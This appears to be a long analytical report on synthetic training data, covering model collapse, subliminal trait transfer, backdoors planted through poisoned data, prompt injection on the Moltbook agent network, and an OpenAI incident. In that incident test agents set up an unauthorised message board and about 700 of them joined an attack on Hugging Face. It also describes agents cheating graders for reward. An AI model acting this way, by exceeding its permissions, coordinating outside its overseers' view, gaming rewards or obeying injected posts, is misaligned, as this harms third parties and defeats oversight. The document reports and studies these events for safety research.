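Here *n* is the number of generations. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs, 111 data points per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 if new data replace the old data, but only about 0.16 if they are added to them. The *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the estimate by 1/*n* as much and adds 1/*n*² as much to the squared error.

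Even with accumulation, the error of an image model trained on faces kept rising slowly, and later generations no longer produced details such as glasses. The regression error stops growing but never returns to its starting level, because the only new data come from models.

On the real web, people keep adding new material too. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, returned to the bell curve and mixed some real numbers into every new batch, without labels to tell them apart. The estimates approach the truth as long as any fixed share of each batch is real, however small, but the speed depends heavily on that share. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the total amount of data, just as it would with real data alone. If the synthetic share *s* is more than half,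 the error falls only in proportion to:

*N*^(−2(1 − *s*))

When 90% of the training data is synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, which is practically unattainable.

This gives a rough guide to when developers should filter out AI-generated text. While such text is a minority of new data, perfect detection brings only a limited gain. At a synthetic share of 90 to 95% and a million data points, perfect detection would help as much as having about 1,000 times more real data. The current figure of nearly 25% looks low enough not to cause concern, but it counts pages that contain some AI text, and the theory covers only the width of a bell curve, while a language model can lose much more. When Turgeman and Tirer tried the same mixtures on an image generator, the results broadly followed the theory, but with a large synthetic share,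 improvement eventually stopped.

### What counts as collapse

Part of the disagreement is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require error to grow without limit, some count any increase in error, and others concern the loss of variety or of rare material. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

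Schaeffer and colleagues think it unlikely that AI text on the web will make future models useless. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so this is not an independent assessment of it.) They expect models to lose some rare material but can't predict how much. That seems the right reading of the evidence. It means a developer can't rule out a problem by looking at average error, because a model can improve on nearly every test while losing what only a few documents contained.

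*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that produced the data had stable sources, but it collapses if unstable data can reach it, even through several other models. The share of synthetic data is therefore not always the right thing to measure. A filter that only checks whether a machine wrote a text would discard good synthetic data, while letting through a person's summary of bad synthetic data. Provenance is more useful because it shows which sources the text draws on.

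### An AI that learns from the people who consult it

People are also part of the loop, since they read AI answers and then write text that later models learn from. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop mathematically.

In their model, everyone wants to know the same quantity, such as the effect of a medicine. Each person makes one observation at the start, and nobody gets any evidence after that. The observations are noisy but equally reliable, so the best possible estimate is their plain average. People then repeatedly revise their estimates, and the AI revises its answer:

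person's new estimate = (1 − β) × contacts' average estimate + β × AI's answer

AI's new answer = ρ × AI's old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's estimates

The number β is how much a person relies on the AI. The number ρ sets how quickly the AI updates, with values near 0 being fast and values near 1 slow. The weights in the second formula are each person's share of the training data. The AI makes no observations of its own and can't check anything against ground truth.

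Everyone eventually agrees on an estimate, which depends on how much each person's original observation counts. Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group and any two people are four times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. Without an AI, the majority's observations get 75% of the influence instead of the 67% its size justifies, because its estimates circulate more.

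The next case adds an AI that weights the two groups in proportion to their size. The minority relies on it heavily (β = 0.9) and the majority hardly at all (β = 0.1). If the AI moves 90% of the way to current opinion at each step, the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues gives the majority 77% of the influence, which is worse than with no AI. If it moves only 10% of the way, the majority gets 70%, which is better than with no AI.

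The fast AI does worse because it picks up estimates already skewed by the majority's conversations and passes them to the minority. It then uses the minority's revised estimates in its next answer as if they were separate evidence. The slow AI keeps more of its first answer, which it formed from the original, independent observations.

Fast updating doesn't always do harm. If both groups in this example rely on the AI equally (β = 0.5), even the fast version reduces the majority's influence to 70%. But a developer rarely knows who relies on the AI or how separate the groups are. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that below a certain value of ρ, practically no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of conditions they consider, while above that value some choices do.

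Giving extra weight to a neglected minority group is also an unreliable fix. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately separate, overcorrects if they mix freely, and makes things worse if they hardly mix at all.

Local systems do better for a different reason. Acemoglu and colleagues suppose that each group has first-hand knowledge of one topic, and that each topic has its own AI, which learns only from the group that knows about it. At any updating speed, these local AIs give better results on both topics than having no AI. Replacing them with a single system that uses the same weights for everything makes the results worse on at least one topic, because no single set of weights can favour the right group on both.

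The argument against fast updating is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that no new evidence arrives, and in that case updating slowly has no downside. During an epidemic, an AI that mostly repeated its first answer would soon be wrong. The result for local systems also assumes that somebody knows which group is well informed, which is often hard to find out. The model still supports filtering that keeps original observations separate from opinions that people formed after consulting an AI. A filter that detects machine-written text can't separate the two, because the people in the model write down their opinions themselves.

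### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and others reported a case in which the training data, unlike the harmful data described so far, did not contain the error that they spread. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student might answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

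The likely explanation requires that teacher and student started out as the same model, so that their weights differ mainly by the changes that gave the teacher the trait. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any task then tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, and the student acquires the trait as a result. This resembles the weight averaging between identical copies that Hinton describes, except that here nobody intends to share anything.

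It is less clear whether the common origin is essential. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number sequences did not transfer a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, which come from different developers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on smaller models and found some transfer. They counted a trial as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

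| Teacher and student | Successful trials | Median gain in successful trials (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Companies often train new models on the output of their own earlier ones, so the stronger effect may be common.

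*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* raises another doubt. It reports that the effect disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer even with full training. The effect seems to depend on the training settings, but knowing this is of little help to a developer who doesn't know which settings are safe.

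A trait can also survive a long chain of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, another fresh copy on that copy's numbers, and so on for ten generations. A filter let through only digits and punctuation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of their three chains because a large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so these rates are probably not typical.

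When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal states still showed a trace of the preference. A behavioural test run only without those instructions would have missed it.

Checking the content of training data more carefully doesn't solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Student models trained on them still picked up the teacher's preference for dolphins. That preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The paper suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. Both could work where content filters fail, because the problem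 comes from the text's source rather than its content.

Using several sources might also help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and others for cases where only a minority of the datasets for a task carry a hidden trait. The method uses consensus among the datasets to keep the trait out of the final answers, but it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait.

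### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting bad training examples with good ones can backfire, though it seems a reasonable precaution when a developer can't find every bad one. They instructed a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to requests from a user called Michael. None of the lists contained any German. A student model trained only on these "poisoned" lists never answered in German.

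The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the instruction. The new student answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. It had acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

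Clarke and colleagues explain this by what the student can tell apart. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together. The student attributes the German habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simplified formula gives the share *L* of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

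*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)]

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it unchanged.

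The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. In the poisoned examples, an assistant was told that its only goal was to pass the grading script, and it cheated on the grading. Developers sometimes add such instructions on purpose, hoping that the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it was 4.5%, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

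These experiments used small models and researcher-designed data, and they tested fine-tuning rather than training from scratch. The effect also requires a trigger that the clean data lack, and in the German experiment it required about 500 poisoned examples. General instruction data, which differ more from the poisoned examples, had a weaker effect or none. So the result doesn't mean that clean data are usually dangerous.

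Poisoned data can have a stronger effect when mixed with clean data, which undermines two common ways of checking data. Training a test model on a suspicious batch alone can make the batch look harmless, and a filter that catches most of the poison may be worse than no filter. In a set of 30,000 lists, the student model never answered in German when all of them were poisoned, but did so 58.7% of the time when 30% were. A filter that replaced 70% of the lists in the fully poisoned set with clean ones would therefore have created the backdoor.

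A developer therefore has to test the model trained on the final mixture, under conditions that resemble each source of data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that give away a source, such as a template or a tag naming the model that wrote the text, though they haven't tested this. Provenance records would still be useful, but they may be safer in a separate file, where a model can't learn to use them as triggers.

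## Moltbook: a social network for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, resembles the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Only AI agents are supposed to write there, while people read. Text posted on Moltbook could reach other agents within seconds, whereas AI-written text usually takes months to reach other models through training data. On 3 March, the site's counters showed 2,852,409 agents, 1,772,183 posts and 12,125,773 comments, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026).

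Within days of the launch, agents appeared to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and planning a secret language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Researchers have since collected several large samples of the site's text, so they can now check how much of the behavior came from the agents themselves and whether they were really talking to one another.

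### A slow routine that made a fast network

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services and other tools. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner first installed a Moltbook "skill", a text file of instructions. The agent then registered with a single request to the site, and the owner confirmed this by email and with a post on X. The owner also wrote files that set the agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls such an agent "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor".

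OpenClaw has a timer called the heartbeat, which regularly wakes the agent and has it work through a checklist. The Moltbook skill told the agent to add a step to download a second checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. The second checklist had the agent look at recent posts, perhaps comment on one and perhaps write one of its own. Agents did this every few hours until 5 February, when the site shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

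Agents check Moltbook at different times, so a new post can be read quickly even if each one checks only every half hour. If 15,000 agents, roughly the number active on a busy day in early February, each check this often at random moments, one of them checks every 0.12 seconds on average. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that when a post received any comments, the first typically came after 55 seconds. Agents therefore began reading posts before anyone could have reviewed them by hand.

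### How a post could become an instruction

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the posts it reads as one stream of text, and it may act on a command in either. Planting commands in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. On Moltbook, an attacker could write a post telling every agent to send its passwords to a certain address. An agent would load this post with the rest of the feed at its next heartbeat. If the agent treated the command as a genuine instruction, it could carry it out with whatever access its owner had given it. It could also repeat the command in a comment, spreading it to other agents much as the doctored image spread in Gu's experiment.

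*When Agents Talk* reports that people got around the site's check on who was an agent and ran large campaigns of spam and hidden instructions. It is much less clear how often agents obeyed, because public posts show the instructions but not what happened on the computers of the agents that read them.

Agents could also influence each other through links. Of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted, 48% led to ClawHub, a directory of skills for OpenClaw agents. A skill is a file of instructions, so an agent that installed one on another agent's recommendation would take on new behaviour, for better or worse.

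On 31 January, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database, so for a time an attacker didn't need to write a post that agents would notice. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's public code contained a key to the database, and that nobody had set the rules that should have limited what the key could do. Matt Schlicht, a co-founder, had said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

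The database held the access keys of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to accounts at OpenAI. An attacker with an agent's key could post under its name. Wiz also changed an existing post as a test, which showed that an attacker could have put hidden commands into posts that were already popular. The site's team closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Moltbook then went offline for a while and replaced every agent's key, but neither step could show which earlier posts were genuine.

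### Who wrote the posts

Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. A short program could register any number of agents, and a person could post as an agent by sending the site a correctly formatted request. Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

Zerhoudi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Of 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, all but eight had exactly one agent. But Wiz counted every registration up to the end of January, while Zerhoudi and colleagues studied mostly active accounts. They found only about 121,000 that had posted by 9 March, so most registered agents probably never wrote anything.

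Each agent was linked to a separate X account, but one person could have opened many X accounts to run many agents. About 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description. Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the site had no bot farms. In a sample of about 406,000 comments, four Moltbook accounts wrote 32%, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of these four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator ran them all.

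The heartbeat offers a possible way to tell agents that post by themselves from agents that people prompt. An agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it what to post will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

*CV* = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

The method counts agents with a coefficient of variation (*CV*) below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. For example, intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a *CV* of 0.18, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a *CV* of 1.3. Applied to 226,938 posts from the first two weeks, the method classed 15.3% of agents as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. These shares leave out the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times.

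The outage is limited evidence for the method. In the first six hours after the site reopened on 3 February, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, as one would expect if attentive owners had reconnected them by hand. But every agent needed a new key, so an early return shows only that an owner was paying attention, not who decided what to post.

A bigger problem is that the two weeks include 5 February, when the interval changed from hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for 40 hours and then exactly every half hour for another 40 would have a *CV* of 1.24, so the method would class it as human-influenced even though it kept exactly to its schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active in March and found 99 of them irregular, although these were plainly automated. One had taken 58,995 actions, typically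 0.012 seconds apart. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence of human influence, and the true share of autonomous posts remains unknown.

Evidence about particular posts is stronger. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that a person used the security hole to write the alarming post about a secret language under an agent's name. Agents often wrote about "my human" because the site's instructions suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. The religion, Crustafarianism, first appeared in a post by an agent that posted at irregular times. The timing alone proves little about whether a person wrote the post, but its announcement that "63 Prophet seats remain" reads like a person's joke.

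Posts also peaked during business hours in Europe and North America, according to an analysis by Zhang and others summarised in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). This could mean that people were prompting the agents, or that many agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night.

### Many comments, few conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. They compared the agents' behaviour with earlier findings about people.

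| Measure | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Links between users that run both ways | 3.3% | 22% (Twitter), 30–60% (Reddit) |
| Threads in which the post's author comments | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

The comparison is rough, partly because the Twitter figure counts who follows whom, while the Moltbook figure counts who comments on whose posts. The collection program also missed some replies deep inside threads, where authors would answer. But Brach and colleagues downloaded full threads from the first 12 days and also found that nearly all comments replied to the post rather than to another comment.

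Many comments also had little to do with the post. A program trained on human debates found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the text they replied to. It classified 34.2% as supporting that text, 1.3% as rephrasing it and 0.01% as disagreeing with it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also give weight to the finding that comments shared only about 3% of their vocabulary with the post. That figure is less damning than it sounds. It is the number of words that two texts have in common, divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. If a post has 120 different words and a comment has 30, ten of which also occur in the post, the comment scores only 7% (10/140), even though it could well be a thoughtful answer.

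Posts and upvotes were very unevenly spread. The "general" community held 63% of all posts, and about two-thirds of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of the upvotes. The account with the highest reputation score had written four posts. More than half of all posts got no upvotes, and a post's length and whether it included a link were poor predictors of how many it got. Agents could therefore learn almost nothing about a post's quality from its votes.

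Some evidence suggests that agents changed in response to the group. Brach and colleagues cite Feng and others, who found that agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kind of content that earned upvotes. The agents would then be responding to the displayed scores rather than to any particular partner, which fits the lack of two-way exchange. In the controlled experiments on conventions, agents adapted to one another quickly, but there they earned points for matching or had no other information to act on. On Moltbook, an agent could ignore every other agent without penalty.

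### What spread without being challenged

Manik and Wang, whose study Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise, examined 39,026 posts and found that about 18% urged readers to do something. Hostile replies were rare, which Manik and Wang took as a sign that the agents regulated themselves. It could equally mean that agents seldom objected to anything. The larger sample supports this second explanation, since its 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. The program that looked for disagreement may have missed polite corrections, but it would have had to miss a great many to undermine this explanation.

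Harmful content was common. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted about 2.5 million posts and comments by their similarity to 44,376 posts that people had labelled. They classed 17.3% as manipulative, a category that includes flattery meant to win control, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Another 7.2% were malicious, such as scams, and the share was 48% among items about economics. The labels are approximate because a program assigned most of them. Ten accounts produced a fifth of the harmful items, and the voting system rewarded them with a total of 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

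Agents also had little to check claims against. Wikipedia accounted for 290 of the 971,325 links. On 25 February the site began to require agents to solve a mathematical puzzle before a post became visible, which tests whether the poster is an AI but doesn't check the post's accuracy. The share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% in the following week. The puzzle may not have caused the increase, because the site also relaxed its rules on following other agents on 25 February.

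### How far the operators could steer the agents

Agents downloaded the checklist again at each heartbeat, so the site's operators could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare activity before and after six changes. They conclude that hard limits worked, but gentle guidance had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

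Their figures only partly fit this rule. Limits on what an agent could do in its first 24 hours came into force on 8 February, and new agents' average number of actions on their first day fell by 88%, but nearly all of that fall was in comments. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts, despite a limit of three. After a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the "general" community began on 14 February, such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, mostly because posts of every kind had become rarer. Their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If that share had not changed, there would still have been only about 4,700 a day.

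Around 1 March, agents received a new checklist with instructions not to post just because some time had passed, to make replying to comments on their own posts the top priority, and to upvote what they enjoyed. The number of posts then fell by 48%, its sharpest fall. But agents took part in 12.7% of the threads under their own posts, compared with 13.1% before, and the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Although these figures cover only four days after the change, they suggest that operators could change how much agents posted much more easily than they could get them to converse or judge quality.

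The operators could also use a cruder control, cancelling all the keys to block every agent at once, as the exchange's computer did to traders in 2010. That stopped posting on the site but could not recall instructions agents had already read or passwords they had already published.

### Moltbook text as training data

Brach and colleagues published a cleaned collection of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments in May 2026. Using a cleaning program, they found that agents had publicly posted passwords, access keys and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Search engines and companies that gather training data could have copied these secrets.

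The team also studied how training on Moltbook posts affects a model. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on the posts at three strengths, did the same with an equal number of Reddit samples, and evaluated the results with two tests. The first, TruthfulQA, measures how often a model picks the true answer to questions that many people get wrong. In the second, a DeepSeek model scored answers to open-ended questions for alignment, or roughly whether they were safe and well-intentioned.

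| Fine-tuning data | True answers | Alignment score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 93.1 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7% | 92.5 |
| Reddit, light | 20.9% | 92.5 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75.0 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4% | 86.9 |

Training on text by AI agents halved the model's truthfulness, but training on Reddit text lowered it nearly as much. The likelier cause is therefore training on unfiltered social media of any kind, rather than AI authorship in particular. The alignment scores are too noisy to rank the two sources, with margins of error of 15 to 17 points for the medium setting. Brach and colleagues call Moltbook "more of a harmless slopocalypse", where "slop" means low-quality AI text.

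That conclusion is fair for average quality, though it is based on tests of one fairly small model. The tests would not have detected a hidden trait of the kind that passed between models through lists of numbers. They also do not show whether a model might memorise a leaked password.

### A machine society or automated broadcasting

Early observers assumed that the agents were acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (February 2026) describes a society with "no human users in the interaction loop". Lin and others studied more than 150,000 agents and reported that, without human guidance, the agents formed communities around themes such as philosophy, finance and their own identity. Posts clustered by theme, but not in the communities set up for those themes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities with more than ten posts mixed nearly all topics,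 and that the chess community discussed other topics but not chess.

The best evidence for the early reading is statistical. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same mathematical patterns as on human sites. For example, a few agents do most of the posting, and interest in a post fades over time in a similar way. But such patterns don't require relationships, because a feed that shows popular posts to more readers can make popularity very unequal even if no agent remembers another. In one difference from human sites, upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments.

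David Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) left open whether the site was a thin imitation of human exchange or a very different kind of social life. Most measurements since then support the first view. The agents mainly broadcast, following instructions from their owners and the site, and people staged at least one of the most famous posts. These findings don't rule out that agents can work together, because Moltbook gave them no common goal and little reason to remember one another. The agents that shared a message board at OpenAI, by contrast, had tasks to solve.

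Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to the Associated Press's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The price is not public. The founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's main AI laboratory. The Next Web quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents, which suggests Meta was more interested in how agents find one another than in what they had posted.

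The site seems to have kept running for months after the sale. An October 2026 revision of the study by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. At the early March rate of about 17,600 posts a day, the site would have needed four more months to reach that many posts. People were also still shaping the content. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, an interview study from September 2026, asked owners how they instruct their agents. According to its subtitle, people keep the agents' posts novel.

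## The OpenAI message board: how 1,200 agents pooled what they knew

Unlike the agents on Moltbook, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI had a common goal in July 2026, because most of them were stuck on tasks that had no proper solution. OpenAI had intended each agent to take a security test alone, but they found a place to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

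Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote before acting. The investigators had AI agents read most of this material, and those agents made mistakes, so many of the counts are approximate. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminology paper on this and similar incidents, caution that saying an agent "believed" or "sought" something describes the text of its reasoning and implies nothing about a mind.

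### Unsolvable tasks, long budgets and a common store

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", secret text that proves it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, each in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

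The people who built ExploitGym estimate that an agent can't succeed through the assigned flaw in 30–40% of cases. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

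An unsolvable task was not enough by itself to make an agent join the board. Even if OpenAI had started only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, yet only about 1,200 joined. Time also mattered, since agents with larger budgets (limits on how much they could reason) tended to join more often. Some agents could keep working for days.

The agents had no approved way to contact one another, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store, which did not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could see traces of what others had downloaded. It could also create folders and put short messages in their names. The package store thus became a way to share information, although nobody at OpenAI had planned it.

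Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this with a theory by the sociologist Robert Merton. When a society stresses a goal but blocks the accepted ways of reaching it, some people find other ways if any are available. The OpenAI agents had a goal, a blocked route and several open ones. Lemieux and Abouzeid don't claim to have tested the theory on AI systems, but the theory fits the figures better than an explanation based only on the model's character, since solvable tasks rarely came up on the board.

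### What training had rewarded

Agents had begun leaving notes for one another two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein data file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents started finding such notes and adding their own.

OpenAI traces the agents' unauthorised communication to its training for teamwork, which teaches models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training also exchanged information when that tool was switched off. One agent would write a note in a shared system, as a memory aid or to see how the system worked, and another would find the note, infer that other agents were present and reply. Because training strengthens whatever leads to a reward, it strengthened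 this behaviour too. In one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication did not become more frequent overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

Training had sometimes rewarded cheating as well. In one task an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward.

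On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a freshly installed package store, which erased everything the agents had written. The security tests resumed the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were leaving messages again. Clearing a shared store does not remove anything a model learned from using it, because that stays in the model's weights.

It is hard to say how much the training contributed, and OpenAI claims only that it probably made the idea more obvious. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the incident and found that one line of configuration listing a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. The agents did not repeat everything from the original incident. None of the 233 that held a key opened the board, so no keys were shared. Agents seem to readily use a board that somebody has pointed out to them. Inventing one is a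 bigger step, and earlier practice may explain why the original agents took it.

### From one request to a crowd

The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had worked out that the flaw it was assigned could not reveal the flag, because the program discards the relevant output. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. Other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in the store a few hours earlier, but the founder did not know about it.

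Three hours after the founder's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, an average of one every nine seconds. After six hours, the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own message had shown the others how. It had mistaken one source for many, as a reader of five documents about bixonimania might.

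By the end of 13 July, agents had posted about 37,000 messages with information or ideas, 19,000 questions or requests, and fewer than 7,000 results. They posted information or ideas more than five times as often as results. A program sorted the messages largely by their opening words, so a message labelled a "result" did not necessarily involve a test.

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. OpenAI withheld part of its name, which Wijk and colleagues print as PHASEONE[big]. The founder decided that the new agent could take over its research and sent it a file of notes. The new agent saved time by not repeating the founder's work, but it also accepted claims without checking them. When it read that the founder had already inspected one piece of code, it reasoned that it didn't need to inspect the code itself.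 The founder also wrongly told it that the grader would reject any flag obtained in an unintended way.

The successor then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents passed parts of their work on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. Agents that happened to have the same task also formed small teams.

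About nine in ten assignments came from agents other than the successor, many agents chose their own work after reading the board, and different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* therefore overstates how much control any one agent had when it describes the result as "a sprawling hierarchy".

### Mailboxes and vetoes

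On 9 July the list of messages had grown so long that agents struggled to read it. One agent created a folder as its personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked others to put their replies in its folder. About eight hours after that a third mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes another agent had looked at it and created its own. That last mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

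In the naming game, agents settled on a letter only because others used it, whereas a mailbox had a practical advantage that gave agents a reason to adopt it even before it was common. But the first mailbox was just as useful as the later ones and still failed, so adoption also depended on agents noticing the idea.

Agents also developed rules for avoiding clashes. They named an "owner" for a shared file, and posted HOLD, STOP or VETO when they wanted others to wait or stop. Sometimes this worked well. In one team, a file went missing and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to write there. It checked what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, put the copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

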